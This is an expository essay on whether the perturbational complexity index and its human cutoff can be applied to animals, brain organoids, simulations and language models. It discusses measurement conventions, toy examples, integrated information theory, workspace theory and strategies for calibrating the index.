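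Ugail and Howard say that their index does not measure consciousness, but a University of Bradford press text, reposted as WNY Chamber's *No, AI isn't conscious*, concludes that AI is not conscious. It describes tests in which damage to GPT-2 sometimes raised a "consciousness-style" score while making the output worse. The tests are a good reason to distrust the score in language models, but a meaningless score cannot show that a model isn't conscious.

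Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, used a quite different kind of perturbation to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro without access to its internal activity. They changed the randomness of its answers, shortened the text available to it, encouraged it to emphasize or downplay its own nature, and instructed it to contradict its earlier self-description. They then checked whether its answers changed as predicted. None of the four predictions held, and three of the failures met the researchers' criteria for a reversal, such as the model's self-description changing to match the framing of the question.

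These results concern the stability of the model's self-descriptions. Hughes and Nguyen recorded no response matrix and calculated no complexity score. They used GPT-5.2 Pro to grade its own answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They declined to estimate the probability that the model is conscious.

Unlike an organoid or a rat, a language model can describe experiences in fluent English. But it learned to write from text by people who describe their own experiences, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences itself. Its answers are an especially poor standard for setting a cutoff if they change with the framing of the question.

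## When the index is undefined and when its value has no calibrated meaning

An attempt to score a new kind of system can go wrong in three ways:

- **No score exists.** If the pulse produces no detectable response, the response matrix is empty and the formula divides by zero. This happens with some brain-injured patients.
- **Many scores exist.** If nobody has settled what counts as a part of the system or a moment in time, two researchers can calculate different values from the same response without either making a mistake. Language models are in this position.
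- **One score exists, but nothing fixes what it means.** The ferret slices gave repeatable scores, but nobody could check those scores against slices known to be conscious or unconscious.

A better-placed pulse may produce a score where the index was undefined, and an agreed set of rules can reduce many possible scores to one. Interpreting that score still requires reference cases.

### Choices that come before the formula

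The formula takes a table of zeros and ones as its input. EBRAINS's public code for the index, *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, assumes that the user has already estimated cortical currents from TMS-EEG recordings. Someone studying another kind of system has to make six choices before reaching that point.

| Choice | What fixes it in a human cortex | What might fix it in a language model |
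|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | Anatomy, and how finely scalp electrodes can locate activity | Nothing agreed: units, attention heads and transistors are all candidates |
| Pulse and its strength | A range of strengths over which waking scores barely change | A similar stable range, if anyone found one |
| Time window and step | How long responses last, and how fast cortical signals change | Nothing agreed: layers, words and chip cycles are all candidates |
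| Baseline noise | The brain's ongoing activity | Nothing, if random sampling is off |
| Rule for zeros and ones | A significance test against that activity | A threshold that the researcher picks |
| Matrix size | The source model and the sampling rate | Whatever follows from the chosen parts and time steps |

Some of the entries for the cortex are researchers' choices. Casali and colleagues could have used 2,000 sources instead of 3,004, and Sarasso and colleagues list the right scale in space and time as an open problem for the brain too. The 300-millisecond window has better support. Waking and unconscious scores separate after about 100 milliseconds. Casali and colleagues point out that it takes about that long for a sensory experience to develop and for signals to travel out through the cortex and back.

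The rule for zeros and ones can fail even when the brain and the pulse stay the same. Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, who introduced PCI-ST in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity* (2019), explain that a fixed threshold assumes a response swinging back and forth around one typical size. Estimated cortical currents fit this assumption well enough. In raw scalp voltages, small fast waves ride on top of larger slow ones, and the fixed threshold detected complexity less well. PCI-ST avoids the problem by trying many thresholds. Its score is largely independent of the sampling rate but still grows with the length of the response.

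Researchers have made these choices in very different ways. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of the resulting measures. In one mouse study, the "pulse" was a puff of air on the whiskers, which affects the cortex only through the senses. In one simulation, researchers continuously stimulated matching regions on both sides of the brain and subtracted the complexity before stimulation from the complexity during it. Breyton and colleagues, in the simulation described earlier, divided one complexity score by another, so stimulation with no effect scores 1 in their simulation and 0 in the other.

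The result can also depend on the system's state when the pulse arrives. Virmani and Nagaraj calculated Φ, the measure from integrated information theory, for a network of three logic gates and found that it ranged from 0.25 to 1.917 depending on which gates were on. In human recordings, 100 or more pulses arrive at different moments, so averaging the responses evens out many such differences. In a language model, the preceding text sets the state, so the result would depend partly on the choice of prompt.

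### A lamp above and below the cutoff

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A lamp is dark until someone presses a button, which serves as the pulse. The lamp then lights for one second, goes dark for one second, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. The lamp is the only part of the system, so the response matrix has a single row. A researcher looks at the lamp at regular intervals, starting a quarter of a second after the press, and writes 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is dark.

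| Time between looks | Number of looks | Start of the record | Patterns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 | 11111111 | 2 | undefined |
| 1 second | 64 | 10101010 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 seconds | 64 | 11001100 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 seconds | 128 | 11001100 | 4 | 0.22 |

The lamp behaves the same way in every case, and only the timing and number of looks differ. In the last three rows, the lamp is lit for half of the looks, so the source entropy is 1 and the score is the number of patterns times log₂(L) / L. For looks one second apart, this gives 3 × 6 / 64, or 0.28. Looking twice as often adds one pattern and raises the score to 0.38, above the human cutoff of 0.31. Doubling the number of looks at this faster rate adds no patterns and lowers the score to 0.22. If the looks are two seconds apart, the researcher always finds the lamp lit and the score is undefined.

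The objection that 64 observations are far too few is fair for perfectly regular systems, because their scores fall towards zero as the record grows. But a longer record doesn't help with less regular systems.

Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, analysed a switch with two positions that tends to stay where it is. Let q be the chance that the switch has changed position between one look and the next. For a very long record, the score approaches

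−q log₂(q) − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Suppose the switch changes on 2.5% of steps. A researcher who looks at every step will get a score that approaches 0.17. One who looks at every fourth step will find that the switch has changed since the last look about 9.3% of the time, and the score will approach 0.45. Their scores will fall on opposite sides of 0.31 however long they record.

The score rises with the interval between samples because samples taken further apart have less in common, so the algorithm has less to copy. Montoya and colleagues note that the data become incompressible, with a score of 1, once the interval is longer than the time over which the system's states are correlated. They found the same link between correlation and complexity in EEG recordings.

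Their switch changes at random, so averaging over many pulses would remove its changes. If a system's response were equally irregular but identical after every pulse, the changes would remain after averaging, and the system's score would depend on the time step in the same way.

Casali and colleagues also faced this choice, but they used the same step for awake and unconscious people. A different step would have shifted both groups' scores, and they could have moved the cutoff to match.

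### Parts and moments in a language model

GPT-2-medium, the small model that Ugail and Howard studied, has 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads and 1,024 units, which are numbers that the model recalculates for every token. Time in this model could mean the passage of one token through the layers, the production of one token after another, or the clock cycles of the chip that runs the model.

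Ugail and Howard measured time in tokens, and state that token time has no direct equivalent in the sampling rate of an EEG. They analysed rhythms that repeat roughly every 7 to 20 tokens and recommend checking whether faster or slower rhythms give the same results, because there was no theoretical reason to prefer that range.

The table shows four response matrices that a researcher could reasonably build for this model. The values in the last column are for matrices in which half the cells are ones.

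| Parts | Time steps | Cells | Patterns needed to score 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units | 24 layers, for one token | 24,576 | about 520 |
| 128 sampled units | 256 tokens | 32,768 | about 680 |
| 384 attention heads | 256 tokens | 98,304 | about 1,840 |
| All 24,576 units | 256 tokens | 6,291,456 | about 86,400 |

The formula adjusts for matrix size, but this can't make the four scores equivalent, because the first matrix covers the processing of a single token and the others cover a passage of text. For the attention heads, the researcher would also have to reduce each head's output from a list of numbers to a single value.

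Transistors are the most literal parts of the machine. A large chip has tens of billions of them and its clock ticks more than a billion times a second, so one second of recording would fill a matrix with more than 10¹⁹ cells. The same model can also produce the same text on different chips with quite different transistor activity, and one chip may serve several users at once. A researcher would therefore have to decide whether the score applied to the model, the chip or one user's conversation.

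Theories of consciousness do not settle the question, because they apply to different descriptions of the machine. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Global workspace theory concerns how a system shares information, which researchers would look for among the model's units and layers.

### A response without noise

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. With random sampling off, it always chooses the most probable token, and in principle two runs on the same prompt match exactly. A researcher could run the model twice on the same text, change one unit slightly in one of the runs, and subtract one run's activity from the other's. Every difference before the change would be zero.

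In a brain, a response has to stand out from ongoing activity. A language model has no such background activity, so every non-zero difference counts as a response. Each layer combines all the units in the layer before, so a change to one unit will alter nearly every unit in the later layers, if only very slightly. If the record starts just after the change, the matrix can fill with ones. The source entropy is then 0 and the index is undefined, as it is for a patient with no response.

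The researcher could avoid this by including layers that the change cannot reach. Suppose she makes the change halfway through GPT-2-medium and records all 24 layers for one token. The matrix would have 12 columns of zeros followed by 12 columns of ones, which divide into only three patterns. The score would be about 0.002, far lower than any sleeper's, but it would reflect only the direction signals travel through the model and where she made the change.

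Casali's significance test, which sets its threshold by shuffling the recordings, produces yet another result. With a single run, half of the shuffles leave the data as they were, so no change can exceed the threshold and every cell in the matrix is zero. With 200 identical runs, the threshold falls to a little under 60% of the largest change, so some cells become ones and count as responses, even though the extra runs add no information. The test works as intended in a brain because the noise differs between repetitions.

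Rounding and noise in real computers don't solve this problem. Computers round every number, so a very small change can disappear after a few calculations and leave some cells of the matrix at zero. The matrix would then depend on whether the computer stored numbers in 16 bits or 32. On a busy server, the order in which the chip adds numbers can also vary slightly from run to run, which creates some noise, but the amount depends on the server.

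A researcher could instead add random noise to the units, or use the variation between prompts as a baseline. Either would produce a usable threshold. But more noise would raise the threshold and leave fewer 1s, so her choice of noise would partly determine the score.

### High scores from very simple devices

Even when a system's parts, time steps and pulse are obvious, its index can be high without suggesting consciousness. The following device is a small version of a standard pseudorandom generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule.

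Six switches stand in a row, all off. At each step, a circuit compares the first two switches. Every switch except the last then takes the setting of its neighbour to the right. The last one turns on if the two compared switches differed, and off if they matched. When all six are off, they stay off.

The pulse consists of turning on the last switch. The settings of the first switch over the next 64 steps, including its setting at the moment of the pulse, divide into 13 patterns:

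0 · 00001 · 000011 · 000101 · 00111 · 101000 · 11100 · 100101 · 10111 · 011001 · 10101 · 011111 · 10

Exactly half of the symbols are ones, so the score is 13 × 6 / 64, or 1.22. It exceeds 1 because the record is short, as with the 16-symbol strings described earlier. The lamp scored 0.28 on a record of the same length.

The switches return to their starting position after 63 steps, so a much longer record would repeat itself and score close to zero. A device of the same type with forty switches and suitable wiring runs for more than a trillion steps before repeating. A record from it as long as Casali's matrix, with 318,424 symbols, would score close to 1, almost twice the average for people who are awake.

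Averaging over many pulses would not lower this score. Casali and colleagues note that the index counts only what the pulse causes through deterministic interactions, which protects it from muscle activity and other random signals. But the switches are deterministic, so they respond identically to every pulse, and the average matches a single response. Turning on any one switch also eventually affects all the others, so the device is not a collection of independent parts.

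The pattern count is still useful for studying such systems. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) used Lempel-Ziv complexity to compare the patterns produced by different cellular automata, which are rows of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. It then tested how well language models trained on those patterns did at reasoning and chess. There the count measures how complex the training data are, so it does not have to be linked to experience.

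The switches show that the formula alone cannot link a high score to experience. They do not show that the index is wrong about people, because a patient's cortex is not a pseudorandom generator and, in the benchmark population, high scores went with reports of experience.

### Fixing the conventions by agreement

Measurement always involves some conventions, so researchers could agree on a set for language models. They might treat units as the parts and tokens as the time steps, change one unit by a standard amount, add a standard level of noise and record for 256 tokens. Two laboratories that tested the same model would then get the same score, which they could use to compare models or to see how further training changed one.

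Such an agreement would produce a number, but it would not show which values, if any, correspond to consciousness. The human conventions were also partly arbitrary, but this did little harm because the researchers applied the same conventions to people known to be conscious or unconscious and then set the cutoff to fit. If using a different number of sources had doubled every score, they would have chosen a cutoff of 0.62.

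PCI-ST shows how much of a method researchers can replace when they have reference cases to calibrate the new version. Comolatti and colleagues set its cutoff using recordings of 108 healthy people who were awake, asleep or anaesthetised. With that cutoff, it detected 45 of 49 minimally conscious patients. Among vegetative patients, all nine who had scored high on the original index also scored above the new cutoff, but so did four of the 34 who had scored low. The two measures can therefore disagree about a patient who cannot report their experience, even though both were calibrated on people whose state was known.

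Rats and mice also have their own scales, and researchers can at least compare those scores with the animals' reactions to pain. Language models have no accepted equivalent. Phua fixed a set of conventions for much simpler agents and got clear, repeatable scores, but the agent with no memory scored highest. The conventions provided no way to tell whether this result revealed something about the agent or a fault in the measure.

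Agreeing on these choices after the results are known would carry a further risk. The matrix size follows from the parts and the time steps, but if each of the other five choices had only three reasonable options, there would be 243 versions of the index. Someone who wanted a particular model to score above or below 0.31 could probably find a version that gave that result. Researchers could guard against this by publishing their choices before testing any model.

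They could also calculate all 243 versions and see whether the scores agree. If a model scored high on every version, its score would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice. The score would still be uncalibrated, because a large pseudorandom generator could score high on many versions too.

To calibrate the score, researchers would need a language model in two states, one agreed to be conscious and the other agreed not to be. They can easily put a model into different states. Ugail and Howard, for example, compared GPT-2-medium explaining a proof with the same model repeating a word, but a cutoff based on that comparison would be calibrated to detect repetition rather than consciousness.

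## Arguments for and against carrying the cutoff to new populations

In a group with no agreed cases of consciousness, researchers have to interpret the index's scores using results from people. They might justify this with a theory of consciousness, with the index's past success, by moving gradually from familiar groups to unfamiliar ones, or by showing that the same mechanism is at work. These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. For example, a good reason to expect rats to score lower when unconscious does not by itself justify using 0.31 as their cutoff.

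### The argument from integrated information theory

In its simplest form, the argument from IIT has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Consciousness is integrated information, in any kind of system.
2. The index measures integrated information.
3. The index therefore measures consciousness in any kind of system.

*‘Consciousnessoids’*, a review of organoid research, makes a similar but more cautious case. It describes the index as a promising way to study organoids and explains the measure by citing IIT's claim that consciousness requires both integration and differentiation.

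The index does not measure integrated information (Φ) as IIT defines it. Sarasso and colleagues explain that calculating Φ requires perturbing every subset of a system's parts to find all the states the system could enter. The index comes from stimulating one or a few places and recording the response. IIT also has a rule for deciding where a conscious system begins and ends. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the rule is to find irreducible sets of parts, called complexes, and a brain may contain minor complexes besides the main one. The index has no such rule, so the researcher has to choose the boundaries.

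Two systems can also behave alike and differ in Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses three small systems that perform the same function and have the same overall dynamics, but whose parts interact differently, giving them different causal structures and different Φ. Even a part that stays inactive contributes to the causal structure, but it adds only a row of zeros to a response matrix. A complex response is therefore at best indirect evidence of high Φ.

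In IIT, the claim that consciousness is integrated information "in any kind of system" applies only to physical systems, and a program is not one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts IIT with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. According to IIT, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system constrain one another.

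Two neurons that excite each other in a brain act on each other physically. If a conventional computer simulates them, they are represented by numbers in memory that don't act on each other. The processor reads one number, calculates a new value for the other and stores it, using the same circuits it would use for other programs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that such a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, rather than form a single causal entity, whatever software it ran, even a flawless simulation of a human brain.

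Under integrated information theory (IIT), which inspired the index, the index therefore cannot be carried over to conventional computers. In the simulation by Breyton and colleagues, a pulse could make the activity up to five times more complex, but a supporter of IIT would not count this as evidence that the computer was conscious. Nor would they count a score of 0.60 as evidence that a language model was conscious.

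According to IIT, a silicon brain would be conscious if its parts acted on one another much as neurons do. Engineers would have to examine a machine's physical connections to tell whether it met this condition, because hardware that does not meet it could also produce a complex response.

Anyone who rejects IIT's claim that computers can't be conscious loses IIT as a reason to trust the index there. A weaker version of the theory is limited to measurable correlates of consciousness. Its supporters don't have to deny that computers could be conscious, but a correlate found in brains may not hold in software. Neither version predicts a cutoff of 0.31, which came entirely from measurements on people.

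### Whether the index's success supports IIT

IIT's supporters can fairly claim some credit for the human results. In 1998, Tononi and the biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness depends on brain activity that is both integrated and differentiated. They predicted that complexity would fall in dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia and during generalised seizures, and would stay high in REM sleep. Most of the relevant data were collected much later, so they could not have fitted their proposal to the results.

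But a result favours one theory over another only if the theories predict different results. The main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, is a version of workspace theory that describes the brain networks involved. Jean-Pierre Changeux, who helped develop it, and Michele Farisco conclude in *About the compatibility between the perturbational complexity index and the global neuronal workspace theory* (Farisco and Changeux, 2023) that the theory and the index are basically compatible. Both connect consciousness with lasting activity that travels through long-distance connections, though they differ on several details.

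| | Workspace theory | The index |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that matter most | Networks in frontal, parietal and cingulate cortex | No particular area |
| How signals must travel | Higher areas broadcast to lower ones, and signals loop between them | Any route counts |
| Onset | Sudden "ignition", which either happens or does not | A continuous score |
| What it concerns | The state of being conscious and its contents | The state only |

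Some of these differences may be superficial. Farisco and Changeux suggest that the frontal areas and top-down pathways in their theory may produce the complexity of the response. Researchers could check this by testing people with extensive frontal damage who can still describe their experiences. If their scores were as high as anyone else's, a complex response would not depend on those areas.

Farisco and Changeux do not treat this compatibility as evidence for workspace theory. By the same reasoning, the index's success gives IIT little advantage over workspace theory, because it supports a broader idea common to both, that consciousness goes with rich, widespread interaction in the brain. Farisco and Changeux also note that the index cannot confirm IIT, given Virmani and Nagaraj's criticism of the link between the two.

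Workspace theory was developed for human brains and does not yet explain what would count as a workspace in every other kind of system, as Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. This limits its use for testing machines, even though it might seem a better basis for doing so because it defines consciousness by what a system does with information. The theory also does not predict how complex a workspace's response to a pulse should be. In Phua's experiment, the agent with a workspace scored lower than the agents without one.

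Bayne and colleagues raise two further objections to validating tests by theory. First, researchers take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously, and their predictions are likely to differ most for the systems least like us. Second, the reasoning risks being circular, because researchers would need to know which organoids are conscious to check whether a theory is right about them, and that is what they wanted to use the theory to find out.

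### How far success in humans reaches

Negro and Mudrik think the index's validity now rests more on its practical success than on IIT, the theory it came from, so a person who rejects IIT can still trust the test. They are especially impressed by how well it predicts recovery. However, in the two patient studies described earlier, only 11 high-scoring vegetative patients had known outcomes, and seven of them improved.

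The index's practical success is a good reason to use it on people similar to those it has classified correctly. To apply the cutoff to a new group, researchers need to assume that the group is similar in whatever respect links a score to consciousness. No number of correct results in the original group can establish that similarity, so even a test that had classified a million people correctly would give us very little confidence about an octopus.

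Researchers have already extended the index to new populations, keeping less of the original method each time. Sinitsyn and colleagues carried the 0.31 cutoff from one group of brain-injured patients to another. Arena and colleagues did not carry over the cutoff when they extended the index to rats, but they reproduced the fall in complexity between waking and anaesthesia.

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes the index as a "generalizable non-behavioral marker of consciousness" in people and animal models. The measurement itself doesn't require behaviour, but researchers relied on behaviour to decide which rodents were unconscious.

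The wider literature on complexity is impressive but has the same limits. Sarasso and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of complexity in sleep, anaesthesia, brain injury, epilepsy and other conditions. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious ones, and the researchers worked from several different theories. However, only 23 of the studies used direct pulses. The review also left out work based solely on animals or models, so it did not cover Pal and colleagues' study of rats, in which complexity rose without any sign of waking.

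Bayne and colleagues stress that a test's specificity depends on the population. Following a spoken command is excellent evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient but poor evidence in an AI system, which may have been built to follow commands. They also discuss validating a new test by showing that it is a variant of an accepted one, as imagining tennis on request is a variant of squeezing a hand on request. This method can validate the new test only in the population where the old one was already accepted. It can therefore validate PCI-ST, as a variant of the original index, in people but not in rats.

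### Extending the index one population at a time

Bayne and colleagues prefer what they call the iterative natural kind strategy. Like Mckilliam, they treat consciousness as a natural kind, so researchers can look for the features that occur together before they have a complete theory. The work proceeds in steps:

1. Give several tests to people who can report whether they are conscious. Tests that agree with the reports and with one another earn a high level of confidence.
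2. Take the same tests to a neighbouring population, together with any new test that suits it, and see which ones still agree.
3. Revise the confidence in each test, both for the new population and for the original one.
4. Use the revised levels of confidence as the starting point for the next population.

The strategy depends on tests that are unlikely to share the same errors. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* compares the index with a measure of awareness based on deep learning. The correlation was 0.87 in sleep, 0.89 under anaesthesia and 0.77 in brain-injured patients. This is encouraging, but both measures rely on EEG, so they may share some errors. The figures also combine people in very different states. Any two measures that separate waking from deep sleep will be strongly correlated across the whole group, even if they rank the complexity of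 two sleepers' brain activity differently.

#### When two tests disagree

Bayne and colleagues suggest using Bayesian reasoning when a patient passes one test and fails another. This means starting from an estimate of how common consciousness is in such patients, then adjusting it for how often each test goes wrong.

Take 1,000 vegetative patients and suppose that 200 are conscious. Suppose that the index detects 95% of the conscious patients and wrongly gives 4% of the others a high score, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that a mental task, such as imagining tennis, detects 38% of conscious patients and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the tests make their errors independently, the disagreements would look like this:

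| Result | Conscious | Unconscious | Share conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| High index, fails task | 118 | 32 | 79% |
| Low index, passes task | 3.8 | 7.7 | 33% |

A patient with a high index who fails the task is probably conscious, because the task misses so many conscious people. Only a third of the patients who have a low index but pass the task are conscious, which is more surprising because passing seems like strong evidence. If the task's false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the share would rise to 83%. The conclusion about these patients therefore depends on a small error rate that researchers would struggle to measure. Bayne and colleagues accept that good starting estimates are hard to find, but they think it helps to make researchers state their assumptions.

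#### Revising the cutoff itself

The same approach can change researchers' opinion of the index. They might, for example, test 50 vegetative patients who reliably carry out mental tasks. If the index detects about 94% of them, as it does in minimally conscious patients, about three should score 0.31 or less. If 15 did, chance would be a very poor explanation.

Researchers could respond by lowering the cutoff to, say, 0.25. But in the 2013 study, at least one volunteer in deep sleep and at least one under each of the three anaesthetics scored higher than that. Researchers would then have to consider whether some of those volunteers had been conscious after all, or whether injury lowers the score and injured brains need their own cutoff. Further tests might show which explanation is better. Either way, a result from patients would change what researchers believed about the original group or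 how they used the original cutoff.

The strategy therefore supports carrying the index to new populations as a provisional test whose cutoff can change, but it gives little support for keeping the cutoff at 0.31 throughout. It also needs other tests at every stage, and these become scarce as the populations become less like us. Patients can attempt mental tasks, and rats can learn, choose and avoid pain. An organoid can do none of these, so there is little to compare its score with.

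Negro and Mudrik also argue that because the strategy begins with features that accompany consciousness in people, it may overlook forms of consciousness that have different features. Starting somewhere else would hardly help, since people are the only population in which researchers can check the tests against reports.

### The dispute over animals

Bayne and colleagues' review includes a chart showing whether seven tests, including the index, apply to 12 populations. The populations include people in altered states, brain-injured patients, babies, fetuses, animals, organoids, AI systems and xenobots (small synthetic organisms built from animal cells). A plus sign means researchers can probably use the test meaningfully in that population, perhaps with changes. A question mark means the test might apply but needs more development, and a dash means it does not apply. A plus and a question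 mark together mean researchers can give the test but would not know how to interpret the result.

In a letter titled *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch (2024) object to several of these ratings and ask why the chart treats the index as potentially applicable to xenobots and AI but not to birds. The question is fair, because researchers can stimulate a bird's brain with electrodes, but they would first have to decide what would count as a pulse in a language model.

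The ratings concern only whether a test can be used at all. A test can receive a plus sign even if its sensitivity and specificity are low, so none of the chart's symbols mean that the human cutoff applies to new populations.

Brown and colleagues' larger complaint is about the order in which populations would be studied. They read the chart as placing animals among the populations furthest from us, to be studied after coma patients and even AI. They would include a wide range of animals from the start. Researchers already have many tests for animals, including tests of learning, of how an animal weighs a reward against discomfort, and of whether it declines a task when it is unsure. Researchers can also compare many species at different ages, which makes it easier to see which results occur together.

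A critic could say that such tests detect learning or decision-making rather than consciousness. Brown and colleagues reply that the index has the same weakness, because it may track states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which could conceivably occur with or without experience.

In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) say they never meant the chart to rank populations by distance from humans. Their review had grouped animals closely related to humans with infants and unresponsive patients, and had described organoids, xenobots and AI systems as clearly further away. They accept that the individual ratings can be challenged, and they do not dispute what Brown and colleagues say about birds.

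They do insist on starting with people. They say that each of the animal tests Brown and colleagues mention was first validated in humans. Rapid eye movements in a sleeping animal suggest dreaming only because people woken from REM sleep describe dreams. They also ask which animals the first phase should include, since few researchers would want to assume that all animals are conscious, even placozoans, tiny, flat sea creatures without neurons.

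Human reports have to come first, because nothing else shows that a high index score under ketamine accompanies a dream. But animal experiments can reveal what causes a high or low score, which scalp recordings from patients rarely can. They also let researchers compare the score with behavioural tests. Neither benefit is available in AI systems, so it would be odd to wait for results from them.

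How distant a population is from healthy adults depends heavily on how researchers measure distance. A newborn baby is much closer to a healthy adult in ancestry than an octopus is, but the octopus may be closer in some mental abilities. A language model is close to us in conversation but extremely distant in physiology. Physiology seems the more relevant standard because the index measures a physiological response.

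### Matching causes as well as scores

Negro and Mudrik believe that any extension beyond people also needs an explicit form of inference. They propose analogical abduction, which combines reasoning from similarity with reasoning to the best explanation. Their example is the discovery that sound consists of waves. Water waves spread from a source and bounce off a wall, and sound spreads and produces echoes. Wave motion explains the pattern in water, and the pattern in sound matches it part by part, so waves are a good explanation of sound too.

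This kind of argument requires the new system to share several properties with the old one, and those properties must be related to one another in the same way in both systems. Negro and Mudrik call this a structure-preserving mapping. The properties must also help explain consciousness, or consciousness must help explain them.

A match between two systems' scores is far from enough to justify applying the same cutoff to both. In sleeping people and many vegetative patients, neurons near the pulse fire and then fall silent together, which seems to keep the score low. A low score in another system supports a similar conclusion about consciousness only if it has a similar cause.

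| System | Likely cause of the lower score | Same cause as in human sleep? |
|---|---|---|
| Rat under propofol | Neurons fall silent after the pulse | Probably |
| Ferret slice without drugs | Neurons fall silent after the pulse | Yes |
| Ferret slice with inhibition blocked | Seizure-like activity | No |
| Patient stimulated over dead tissue | The tissue cannot respond | No |
| Phua's workspace agent | Many parts depend on a few shared numbers | No |

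The analogy with humans is strongest for the rat. It has a layered cortex and a thalamus, it sleeps and wakes, and its brain responds to a pulse with a sequence of events similar to that in humans. These similarities support interpreting its low score as we would a person's, provided that an awake rat is conscious.

A shared cause is not enough to justify carrying the cutoff to the ferret slice. Silent periods may explain how a brain that normally supports consciousness loses it, but that gives no reason to think a slice gains consciousness when they stop. To apply the cutoff to the slice, researchers would need to know what else consciousness requires and whether the slice has it.

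Even in mammals, silence may not be the important cause. Sarasso and colleagues describe another candidate involving large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex. The upper part of each neuron receives feedback from other cortical areas and the thalamus, while the lower part mainly receives signals coming up from the senses. In rodents, several anaesthetics disconnect the two parts, which could stop distant areas from influencing one another. Researchers have not yet shown that this happens across the whole brain, or in sleep and coma. If this disconnection proved to be the crucial change, they would have to look for an equivalent in animals that lack these neurons.

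High scores need the same scrutiny, because a pseudorandom generator also gives a complex response to a pulse but is otherwise unlike a waking cortex.

Negro and Mudrik also advise caution with negative results. A test built around one form of consciousness may miss other forms and, if consciousness comes in degrees, may also miss levels below its threshold. A low score should therefore reduce our confidence that an octopus is conscious much less than it would for a well-tested patient. Negro and Mudrik leave open how much similarity a mapping needs, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a bird's brain and still disagree about whether the index applies to it.

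### Calibration where nobody can report

Michel's defence of calibration, described at the start, gives some support to the view that these difficulties are ordinary. Thermometers improved on sensations of heat, so a flawed standard need not rule out a good measure of consciousness either.

Michel calls the comparison of independent procedures concordance-calibration. He also describes model-calibration, in which researchers predict how a single procedure would behave with and without a suspected source of error, then check which prediction fits the results. Physicists calibrate atomic clocks this way, by modelling how magnetic fields and collisions between atoms affect the readings.

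His main example of model-calibration is an experiment by Fleming and Dolan (2010). Participants briefly saw a string of letters, decided whether it was a word, and bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. A high bet might indicate that they had seen the letters consciously, but people who hate losing money may bet low even when they are fairly sure. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler and a loss-averse one would bet, and the participants bet like the loss-averse one. Other researchers then designed versions of the task in which nobody could lose money.

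Researchers can use models to calibrate the index even for subjects that cannot report whether they are conscious. They can simulate how fewer electrodes, a different time window or a few false positives would alter a rat's score, and correct for these effects. The score would then measure complexity more accurately, but it would not establish how complex a conscious rat's response should be, because no accepted model connects complexity to consciousness.

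Concordance-calibration needs at least two procedures that deserve some trust from the outset. Michel finds them using two modest principles: the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Performance on a visual task and reports of what was seen are therefore both some evidence of consciousness, and every procedure he discusses relies on one or the other.

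His methods can work with some animals. He mentions a study in which rats judged the orientation of a pattern and could then either start another trial or wait for a sugar pellet, which came only if they had been right. Waiting works like a bet on the answer, so researchers could compare it with a rat's index.

Machines are a harder case because the principle that good performance suggests consciousness seems obvious for people but lacks that initial support for software. Software that reads number plates can identify letters very accurately, yet hardly anyone takes this as a sign that it sees them consciously.

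Michel also argues that a procedure only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. If two conditions share the same errors, the comparison between them can be sound even though each measurement is biased. In the rodent studies, for instance, the position of the wires affected an animal's waking and anaesthetised scores alike. This helps to explain why the contrast between waking and anaesthesia has been extended further than the cutoff.

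Michel's argument counters the general claim that measures of consciousness cannot be calibrated. He does not say that researchers have already calibrated one, and his reasoning does not extend to every system. The first thermometers could be checked against people's feeling that one thing was hotter than another, which they already had some reason to trust, but nobody has an equivalent starting point for an organoid.
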